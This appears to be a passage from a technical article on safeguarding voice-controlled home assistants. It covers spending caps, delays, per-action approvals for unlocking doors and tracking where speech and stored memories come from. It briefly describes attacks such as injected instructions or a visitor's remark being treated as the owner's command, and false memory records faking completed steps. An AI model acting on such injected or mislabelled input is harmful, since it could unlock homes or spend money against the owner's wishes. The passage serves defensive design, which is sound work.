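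A delay helps when waiting causes little inconvenience and someone is likely to notice the mistake. If the owner catches 90% of mistaken $200 transfers during a 24-hour wait, the average loss per mistake falls from $200 to $20. A delay is little use for unlocking a door, because residents carrying shopping in the rain won't accept a five-minute wait, and it might not deter a burglar.

Caps still work if every earlier check has failed. If an attacker can place n orders in a month, the most they can spend is

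loss ≤ min(n × $50, $150).

The monthly cap limits the loss to $150, when 20 orders could otherwise cost $1,000. A program outside the language model has to keep the running total, because an agent may miscount its spending or read a false record of it. Wang and colleagues describe a system called Proof-of-Execution Memory, in which the trusted software that carries out actions keeps a tamper-evident record of them. False information in the agent's memory then can't make a required step appear to have already happened.

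Approval rules should depend on a command's effects rather than its name. If a "good morning" routine turns on the lights and unlocks the door, the whole routine needs the same approval as unlocking the door, or the assistant should run it without unlocking the door.

Each approval should also cover one action with fixed details. CaMeLoT can record a confirmation and keep that record for the rest of the plan, which is enough to check the order of steps. With locks, however, the same record could let one fingerprint approve unlocking the front door and then the garage. Tying the approval to a named entrance and cancelling it after use would prevent this.

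For the household described earlier, only about half of the confirmations under this policy would involve a phone or a key fob.

### Information about the sound

The "required source" column is the hardest to implement with current designs. Wang and colleagues find that the controls on agents' actions rarely use the speaker's authority, the intended addressee or the source of the sound as inputs. They write a permission decision as P(ŝ, d̂, u, c), where ŝ is the inferred source, d̂ the inferred addressee, u the operation and c the context. Most execution controls in effect calculate only P(u, c), so they can forbid unlocking after midnight but can't treat the owner's request differently from speech from the television.

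The missing information often exists earlier in the system. A wake-word detector produces a score, a voice check produces a similarity measure, and another model may have judged whether anyone was speaking to the device. But if the recogniser passes on only a transcript, the program that controls the lock receives none of this. Wang and colleagues argue that the system has to keep each request linked to its source, addressee and authority through transcription and every later change of format.

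A request could include, alongside its text, a small record of whether the sound came from a live microphone or a file, how well the voice matched, how likely it was that the person was addressing the device, and which session the request belonged to. The language model should not be able to edit this record. Otherwise, an injected instruction could cause the model to mark that instruction as the owner's.

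These values are still guesses, so a fixed rule that relies on them inherits their errors. It would be safer to let them add restrictions but never remove the need for approval. For example, a low addressee score could stop an unlocking request before it reached the owner's phone, but even a high score would not let the request skip the fingerprint check.

In the earlier illustration, the owner mistakenly approved a request from stray speech about once every four years. An addressee check that passed 8% of such requests would reduce that to about once every 52 years. If it also rejected 8% of genuine requests, someone who unlocked the door by voice once a day would repeat themselves about 29 times a year. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because stray speech that has already passed several checks sounds unusually like a request.

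The assistant also has to keep a record of who made a request for as long as the request can influence its actions. A visitor might tell a shared assistant that the family likes the back door left open for deliveries. If the assistant stores this as a general preference, it could later treat it as the owner's wish when making a plan. Wang and colleagues describe PPMF, a system that stores the source of each memory separately, so that summarising or merging memories can't turn a visitor's remark into an instruction from the owner. PPMF considers that source before allowing a high-risk tool call.

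The policy should also hold when the network fails, since many assistants divide their work between the home and remote servers. Wang and colleagues say that a backup mode may offer fewer functions but shouldn't expand authority, discard provenance or bypass confirmation. If the internet connection fails and the assistant can't reach the owner's phone, it should refuse to unlock the door by voice instead of accepting a spoken "yes", and the owner should still have a key.
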